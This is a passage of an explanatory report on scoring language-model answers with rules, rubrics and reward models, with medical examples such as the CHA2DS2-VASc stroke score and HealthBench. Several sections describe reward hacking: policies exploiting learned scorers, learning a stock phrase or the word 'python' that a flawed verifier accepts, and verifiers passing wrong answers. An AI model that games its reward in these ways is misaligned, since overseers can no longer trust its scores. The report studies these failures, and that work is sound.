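# Rule-Based and Preference-Based Scoring of Language Model Answers in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Fields

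## How a model's answer is scored: rules, checklists and preferences

Rule-based scoring and preference-based grading are two ways to score a language model's answer so that training can make good answers more common. Rule-based scoring checks the answer against requirements written in advance, such as giving the correct dose or telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. In preference-based grading, a person or another model reads two or more answers and picks the best one overall. Developers use both methods, often in the same training run. The choice matters most in medicine, law and similar fields, where a fluent wrong answer can injure someone. Many developers in these fields favour rules wherever they can write them.

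A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Pre-training on a very large body of writing teaches it to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and so, token by token, to every possible answer. Developers then usually fine-tune it on sample answers. Reinforcement learning comes after this, as a loop:

1. The model samples one or more answers to a prompt.
2. A scorer gives each answer a number, the reward.
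3. An update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers likelier and low-scoring answers less likely.

The loop repeats over thousands of prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a way of choosing answers. The loop works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so researchers can use it with both rules and preferences.

Most training recipes also penalize the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the scorer is accurate. A policy that drifts far from that text may fall into *reward hacking*, in which its score rises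 while the quality the score is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

### Turning preferences into a number

When people score answers out of ten, their marks vary from rater to rater and from day to day. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this inconsistency as the reason for showing people two answers and asking only which is better. Human comparisons cost money, so developers collect a limited number and use them to train a *reward model*, itself a language model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model can then give any new answer a single score. Training a policy, the model that writes the answers, to increase this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

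The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. To fit a reward model, developers take pairs in which a rater has already chosen an answer and adjust the model's parameters to make those choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability. This loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, but 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer two points below, which leads to a much larger adjustment of the parameters.

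To train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and an answer with a high score is probably better than its rivals but may still be unsafe. If both answers contain the wrong dose, the rater still picks a winner. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, partly addressed this problem in Sparrow,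 a dialogue agent from DeepMind. Raters could mark all the answers in a comparison as poor, and training then pushed the scores of those answers below zero.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the starting model.

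### Scoring an answer against its siblings

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the prompt was. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, deals with this by training an extra model to estimate the reward that the policy can expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra model and takes the average of several answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each answer receives an *advantage*:

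advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a question, three of them right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.375 and the population standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a right answer has more weight in the update when right answers are rarer.

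If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) discusses this failure as advantage collapse. It happens often when a score has only two values and the prompt is too easy or too hard. Each answer also receives a single advantage that applies to the whole answer, so a sound deduction and a blunder on the way to the same correct total both become more likely.

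### Who decides, and on how many things

Discussions of scoring tend to conflate two distinctions. The first is whether a learned judge or a program scores the answer. Verma uses it to separate preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge, from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. The second is whether the score is one overall verdict or a sum of smaller ones. Both judges and programs can produce either kind of score.

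The phrase "rule-based" adds to the confusion because it describes two kinds of scoring. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) uses it for copies of GPT-4 that classify answers according to a written rubric. Guo and colleagues use it for a program that compares a final answer with a key. This report calls both scores *rule-based rewards* because both are derived from stated rules, but a language model applies the rules in the first case and fixed code applies them in the second. Only the code produces a *verifiable reward*, a score that is the same every time. The *verifier* is the program or model that decides whether an answer meets a rule, and an *LLM judge* is a language model that grades answers.

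A score with parts needs two further terms. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which an answer meets or fails. *Aggregation* is the formula that turns those verdicts into a single number, and the result is a *decomposed reward*. Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells:

| | One overall verdict | Several verdicts, then aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| **A program decides** | Exact match with a reference answer | Stepwise program check |
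| **A judge decides** | Reward model | Rubric with an LLM judge |

A reward model is also software, and with its parameters frozen it gives the same answer nearly the same score each time. But it belongs in the bottom row because its standard comes from learned parameters, so nobody can look it up.

### One patient, four scores

The CHA2DS2-VASc score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form. Doctors give 2 points for an age of 75 or over (1 point from 65 to 74), 2 for a previous stroke, and 1 each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease and female sex. A 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes but none of the other conditions scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, or 4 on a revised version that omits the point for sex. A score of 5 is well above the level at which guidelines recommend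 an oral anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but increases bleeding.

Imagine a model that must state her score and advise on treatment, and three answers that it might produce:

- The *careful* answer lists the right points, reaches 5, recommends an anticoagulant and asks for a check of bleeding risk and kidney function, all in clipped clinical shorthand.
- The *miscounted* answer is warm and easy to follow. It gives 1 point for age, reaches 4 and recommends an anticoagulant, with no word about bleeding or kidneys.
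- The *lucky* answer gives 1 point for age and 1 for a vascular disease that the patient does not have. The errors cancel, the total is 5, and the answer recommends aspirin, which is a poor substitute.

An exact-match program compares the total with the key. It gives 1 to both the careful and the lucky answers, even though the lucky answer's treatment advice is wrong, and 0 to the miscounted answer, whose advice is right. The lucky answer is a *false positive*, a bad answer that the verifier accepts. A *false negative* is a good answer that the verifier rejects, often because the program could not find the total in the text. When *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used three ways of locating answers to competition mathematics problems instead of one, measured scores sometimes rose by as much as 10 points. For grade-school sums, *Tulu 3* took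 the last number in the response as the answer. Under that rule, a miscounted answer that ended by recommending "apixaban 5 mg" would pass here, because the program would mistake the dose for the stroke score.

A stepwise program check needs a more structured answer, with a field for each of the seven risk factors, one for the total and one for the treatment, which is picked from a fixed list. The careful answer passes all nine comparisons. The miscounted answer gets age and total wrong and scores seven, while the lucky answer gets age, vascular disease and treatment wrong and scores six. This check detects the errors, but equal weights count the wrong drug the same as a mistake about age. A different aggregation formula, such as giving zero to any answer with the wrong drug, would widen the gap between the miscounted and lucky answers.

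Suppose a physician writes a rubric with five criteria. The answer should give 2 points for age (weight 3), reach a total of 5 (weight 2), recommend an oral anticoagulant (weight 5), advise checking bleeding risk and kidney function (weight 3), and use language the patient can follow (weight 2). An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion. If it judges correctly, the careful answer earns 13 of 15 marks (losing only the 2 for plain language), the miscounted answer earns 7, and the lucky answer earns 2. The rubric covers free text and safety advice that the program had no field for, but every verdict now depends on how a model reads the answer.

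A reward model returns one number per answer and no reasons. That number depends on the raters whose choices the model learned from. Cardiologists would probably catch the miscount, but lay raters might not. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If the reward model gave the miscounted answer 1.7 and the careful one 1.2, the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers the miscounted answer would be 62 per cent.

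| | Exact match | Stepwise program check | Rubric with an LLM judge | Reward model (invented scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 9 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 1.2 |
| Miscounted | 0 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 15 | 1.7 |
| Lucky | 1 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 15 | −0.5 |

### Where the methods came from

Scoring by preferences came before scoring by rules. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trace the spread of RLHF to work by Christiano and colleagues on games and simulated robots, where human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions was enough to learn a reward. InstructGPT applied the method to a general-purpose assistant in 2022. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave raters loose instructions, mostly letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For Sparrow, also from 2022, Glaese and colleagues instead wrote 23 short rules. Raters tried to make the agent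 break one rule at a time and were then asked whether it had. A rule model learned to estimate the probability of a violation, and the reward added this estimate, averaged over all the rules, to a preference score and some programmed checks for validity and concision. Raters who tried to break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made the answers more popular but had also increased violations. Training did not improve compliance with some rules, including the one against giving medical advice, perhaps because the agent found convincing web pages to support such advice. The team also warned that its list of rules was far from complete.

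For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI wrote rubrics that sorted answers into classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content, and had GPT-4 apply them. Its *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) later split such rubrics into yes-or-no propositions. Programs were already scoring mathematics and code when *Tulu 3* gave the practice its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in 2024. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while the average over six safety tests, which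 the program did not reward, fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous. Guo and colleagues trained a first version, R1-Zero, on two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the model's final answer, given in a required format, with the answer key, or ran its code against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model enclosed its reasoning in designated tags. During training, accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and neither reward penalised these faults.

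The released model, the best-known success of program-checked rewards, therefore also relied on preference rewards for what programs could not check. The team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another DeepSeek model rather than by people. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. The final stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, from 62.1 to 87.6, but changed its mathematics and coding scores much less.

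### The case for rules where errors are costly

Developers of medical models have adopted this split between rules and reward models. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes rule-based rewards for questions with a checkable answer, such as a diagnosis taken from a textbook or a case history, and a reward model for the rest. It names high reliability as the main advantage of rules but gives no error rate to support the claim.

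A program gives the same answer the same score on every run, whereas a human rater or an LLM judge may not. A stronger argument for rules, made by Guo and colleagues, is that a policy can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a learned scorer, and that this becomes more likely the longer training continues. They therefore did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. But *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation with program-checked rewards too, with average performance across tests usually falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

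Rules are also easier to inspect than a reward model. A cardiologist can read "2 points for an age of 75 or over" and object to it, but cannot check the 6 billion parameters of InstructGPT's reward model in this way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists underspecified instructions to raters as one source of bad behaviour, and a written rubric lets people see and correct the specification.

Checking an answer by comparing two strings takes almost no computing power, while a reward model needs raters, training and, once the policy has learned to exploit its weak spots, retraining. However, someone still has to write the answer key or rubric for the check, and in medicine that person is often a specialist.

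Lastly, rules can show which requirement an answer failed. Glaese and colleagues wanted separate judgements so that they could see which rule Sparrow had broken and collect more data on it. If a hospital reviewed the miscounted answer above, the stepwise check would show that the error was in the points for age, while the reward model would give only the score of 1.7.

Of these advantages, repeatability and low running costs come from using a program, while the ability to locate a failure comes from splitting the score into parts. Exact match is therefore repeatable and inexpensive to run but can't locate a failure, as the lucky answer shows. A rubric with an LLM judge locates failures but is less repeatable and costs more to run. Only the stepwise program check has all the advantages listed, and it works only where experts can reduce a good answer to fields and permitted values. They can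 do this for the stroke score, but mostly not for advice to a frightened patient who has already had one serious bleed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, saying that dependable rewards for tasks such as writing are an open problem.

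## What theory predicts about each kind of score

The DeepSeek team kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because a policy can learn to exploit them. Researchers at OpenAI had already measured how quickly that happens. Other theorists have studied verifiers that make mistakes and incomplete objectives. All of these results depend on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

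### Over-optimising a preference score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can push up a reward model's score before real quality starts to fall. Human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and treated its score as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against one of the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

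They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained policy's answers. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in twenty, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

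Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score gained over the starting model follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain shrinks. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the gain to 1.16, although the small reward model gives the chosen answers even higher scores. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

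Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it held. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have, though the team warned that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra words stop helping. Noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If its score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the score is real, so a higher score still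 means a better answer on average.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well.

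More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. This square-root curve fitted their data closely, though plain log M fitted almost as well. They too used a large reward model instead of people, and they have not tested the law by training a policy. They also assume in their proof that answer quality follows a bell curve, which may not suit medicine, where a few answers are disastrous.

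### What pooling raters does to the score

The gold model in these experiments represented one consistent set of preferences. Real raters, including physicians, have different preferences, and a reward model is trained on all their choices together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's profession. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer, across all raters and alternatives.

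Imagine that a patient on an anticoagulant asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. It is a risky combination because both drugs promote bleeding. Two lay raters and a clinician rank four answers:

| Answer | Lay rater 1 | Lay rater 2 | Clinician | Average share preferring it to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance with no warning | 1st | 1st | 4th | 0.67 |
| Short warning | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 0.78 |
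| Long warning in jargon | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 0.44 |
| Refusal to answer | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 0.11 |

The reassuring answer beats each of the others by two raters to one, yet the short warning gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that wins every head-to-head contest. Here the failure happens to protect the patient. But if the developers had collected comparisons of only the first two answers, the reassuring one would have scored higher, by 0.67 to 0.33. The order of the two answers therefore depends on which other answers were in the data, which nobody chose with this patient in mind.

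The count also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. The clinician ranked the reassuring answer last, and her ranking would count the same if she had objected to its spelling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit of each answer from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit when, roughly, disagreement among raters affects every answer alike, as random noise would. Specialists' objections don't meet this condition because they concern particular answers. The Borda theorem itself assumes that data are unlimited, that all pairs are equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

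The researchers looked for the effect in a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained on the harmlessness choices and 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both. When the model trained on both predicted a range of scores for each answer and the researchers used the low end, the rate fell to 13.4 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. This method can be used without knowing which instruction each rater followed.

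### Random and exploitable errors in a verifier

A verifier has no tastes to pool, but it makes mistakes. Let p be the chance that the policy answers correctly, f0 the false-positive rate and f1 the false-negative rate. Correct answers contribute p(1 − f1) to the expected score and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)f0. Added together, these give

expected score = f0 + (1 − f0 − f1)p

If f0 is 0.10 and f1 is 0.20, a policy that is right with probability p has an expected score of 0.10 + 0.70p. A policy that is right 30 per cent of the time scores 0.31, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.52, so a 30-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by 21 points. GRPO subtracts the group mean from every score, which cancels the constant f0 and leaves the factor J = 1 − f0 − f1, the average amount by which a right answer outscores a wrong one. When J is 0.70, training still pushes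 the policy towards right answers, but more weakly. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy needs about 1.4 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong answers score higher on average and training makes the model worse.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects error rates that can be put into the formula. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. An LLM verifier on the same set accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones, so J was 0.50, which halves the signal. A weak LLM judge applying medical rubrics had error rates of 10.3 and 6.8 per cent, measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, so J was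 0.83.

With a KL penalty, verifier errors don't just delay learning but also lower the accuracy the model can reach, however long it trains. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by exp(J/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is right 30 per cent of the time and λ is 0.5, a perfect verifier (J = 1) raises its accuracy to 76 per cent, while a verifier with J = 0.70 raises it to 63 per cent.

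Experiments match the formula only roughly. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, still reached 72.0 per cent on the mathematics set, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level (J = 0.40). False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J, a difference the formula does not account for.

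The derivation assumes that the false-positive rate, f0, is constant, but f0 can change if the policy can influence which wrong answers pass. Suppose an LLM judge accepts every right answer and also any answer containing the phrase "in line with current guidelines". Of every 100 answers, 30 are right, 7 are wrong but contain the phrase, and 63 are wrong without it. f0 is 7/70, or 0.10, as before. The mean score is 0.37, so a wrong answer with the phrase gets the same advantage as a right one, +0.63 before scaling. The phrase may well be easier to learn than the right answer, because the right answer differs from patient to patient while the phrase is always the same. Once every answer contains the phrase, f0 is 1 and the expected score is 1 regardless of p.

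Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause a plateau or a collapse, even when they are rare at first. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the policy gained too little from exploiting it. Wrong answers that pass for reasons the policy cannot reproduce behave more like random errors. A low error rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks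 were mathematical.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when wrong answers that pass the verifier take over. They assume a verifier that never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and they treat training as a smooth climb up the expected score. The score can then only rise, but the share of wrong answers among those accepted can rise with it. If acceptance goes from 50 to 52 per cent while that share goes from 40 to 43 per cent, the proportion of all answers that are correct falls from 30.0 to 29.6 per cent. The share changes for two reasons. First, training reinforces wrong answers that pass in proportion to how common they already are. Second, whatever the model learns by moving from rejected answers towards correct ones may also favour the wrong answers that pass or work against them.

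They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. Suppose the same verifier accepts only correct answers in one case and some wrong answers in another. The prompts, answers, scores and parameter updates are identical in both cases, so any test based on them would flag a problem equally often in each. For the same reason, no adjustment based on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. That requires outside knowledge of which answers are right. The proof does not rule out getting this knowledge by having a clinician read a sample of accepted answers.

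The verifier in their experiment has the same flaw as the exact-match program that accepted the lucky answer about stroke risk. A small Qwen model with half a billion parameters had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The team then added a correction that used true labels for some accepted answers, which made the audited errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter. They had designed the task to produce this failure and had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the examples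 were wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The result therefore shows that the collapse can occur and that a modest number of audits can prevent it, but not how often it occurs elsewhere.

### When the rules leave something out

A verifier can apply every rule correctly and still train a model to give bad answers if an important rule is missing. Gupta and Joshi distinguish missing criteria from wrong verdicts in rubric scoring, because a better judge corrects only the wrong verdicts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the general theory of missing criteria.

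In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and would like more of each, but the attributes all depend on a limited resource. A machine optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. The first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because keeping it any higher would take resources that the machine could use to increase an attribute in its objective.

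This is not always disastrous, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically the case when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then for any level of welfare, a low enough floor on the omitted attribute leaves the person below that level. The proof is by contradiction and considers the acceptable state that scores highest on the machine's objective. The machine can score higher still by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute, so the state it is moving toward cannot be acceptable.

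The paper's example is a feed of recommended content, but the same arithmetic applies to a medical answer of limited length. Suppose the answer is scored on four qualities: correct diagnosis, correct dose, safety advice and clarity. Its value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of those scores can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only diagnosis and dose, and the starting model is strong on safety advice and clarity.

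| | Diagnosis and dose, each | Safety advice and clarity, each | Rewarded sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training improves the answers up to the middle row and makes them worse after it, while the rewarded sum keeps rising. Gao and colleagues' curves have the same shape, but for an entirely different reason. Whether the criteria are added up or combined by an all-or-nothing rule makes no difference to a quality they don't include.

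The most doubtful assumption here is that the qualities of an answer compete with each other. If answers can run long, a model can add a sentence of safety advice while giving up very little else, and learning to diagnose well may improve the advice too. Training also stops well short of the limit that the theorem describes. The theorem is more reliable where answers must be short, or where a quality that the score omits directly lowers the score, as a frank "I am not sure" might under exact match.

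Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to keep the attributes that the objective omits unchanged, which is difficult without a list of them. The second is to revise the objective at each stage of training to cover whatever would currently benefit the person most. For a rubric, this means that physicians read new answers and add criteria between rounds. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the machine changes things slowly relative to the revisions and does not waste resources.

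Economists found the same problem in contracts between people. A contract cannot provide for every event, because drafting is costly, people make mistakes and some terms are impossible to enforce. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that such contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. For example, a court would probably hold a builder responsible for leaving a gas pipe open, even if the contract did not mention it. A reward has no such implied terms. A model may have learned the customs of medicine in pre-training, but training that rewards only the stated criteria does nothing to preserve them.

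Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In the standard example, a bonus for test scores leads teachers to spend less time fostering curiosity and judgement, which tests don't measure. The best contract may be a flat wage if both tasks compete for the same attention, the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker would put some effort into both without a bonus. Similarly, a policy starts training from a model that already has some good habits. The counterpart of a weak bonus is training with fewer steps or a heavier KL penalty, and the case for it is stronger when the qualities that the rules cannot measure are more important.

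### Omissions in a learned preference score

Preference-based grading seems to avoid all this, because a rater sees the whole answer. If a warning about bleeding is missing, a clinician can mark the answer down even if nobody wrote a rule about warnings. Even a weak penalty for an omission is much better than none. In the four-quality example, suppose raters give safety advice and clarity half the weight they give diagnosis and dose. Training to the limit then ends at a true value of 19.0 out of a maximum of 20. Any relative weight above one seventh leaves the answer better than it was at the start.

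The reward model has to learn this weight from raters' choices, though. Lay raters who do not know that ibuprofen is dangerous with an anticoagulant give the warning no weight, or negative weight if it makes the answer longer. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limit of their study, because their curves cover the gap between the reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people really want, which arises when raters choose an answer that only looks right. Even when the labels are good, the reward model may not learn the weight. If a drug interaction decided one comparison in 1,000, a set of 33,000 would contain 33 such comparisons, and the reward model might learn nothing from so few. Gao and colleagues compare such a failure, in which the reward model does not depend on a feature that matters, to the omitted attributes described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

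A preference score therefore avoids the omission problem only to the extent that its raters notice the omission and the reward model learns from their choices. Otherwise the problem remains and is harder to see, because people cannot read a reward model as they can a rubric. Someone has to suspect the gap and then test for it with pairs of answers that differ only in the warning.

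## Agreement studies: how consistently people and models grade

Rubrics depend on judgement too, because a person or a model must decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Even physicians often disagree about that. Researchers measure this disagreement by giving the same answer to several graders. Much of the medical evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of test conversations that OpenAI published in 2025.

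### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark of similar design, report that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two of them: an answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant, after a missed one. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

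score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning intravenous fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the answer never directs the clinician to emergency help. The answer, from the company's own assistant, mentions fluids but gives no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it scores (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. An opening line telling the clinician to call for help would have raised this to 17/25 = 0.68. Leaving out that instruction lowers the total by 20 points because the answer misses the 10-point reward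 and also receives the 10-point penalty.

*JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation by Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), defines a model's overall score as its average over all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues instead limit each answer's score, which would hide how far below zero a dangerous answer fell.

Physicians wrote most of the criteria each for a single conversation. Another 34, the *consensus criteria*, apply to many conversations and cover general matters, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral early and clearly. The consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion.

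### Physicians and LLM judges on the same criteria

To validate GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' on the consensus criteria, using macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", an F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts that physicians also gave with the share of physicians' verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It is stricter than raw agreement when one verdict is much more common. Physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so a judge that always said "met" would have 77 per cent agreement but a macro-F1 of 0.44.

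GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample, they got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. Studies of other rubrics have given somewhat higher figures:

| Rubrics | Physicians with each other | LLM judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench consensus criteria, rerun by Agnoli and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.71 (GPT-4.1) |
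| Japanese adaptation by Hisada and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.85 (nine judges) |
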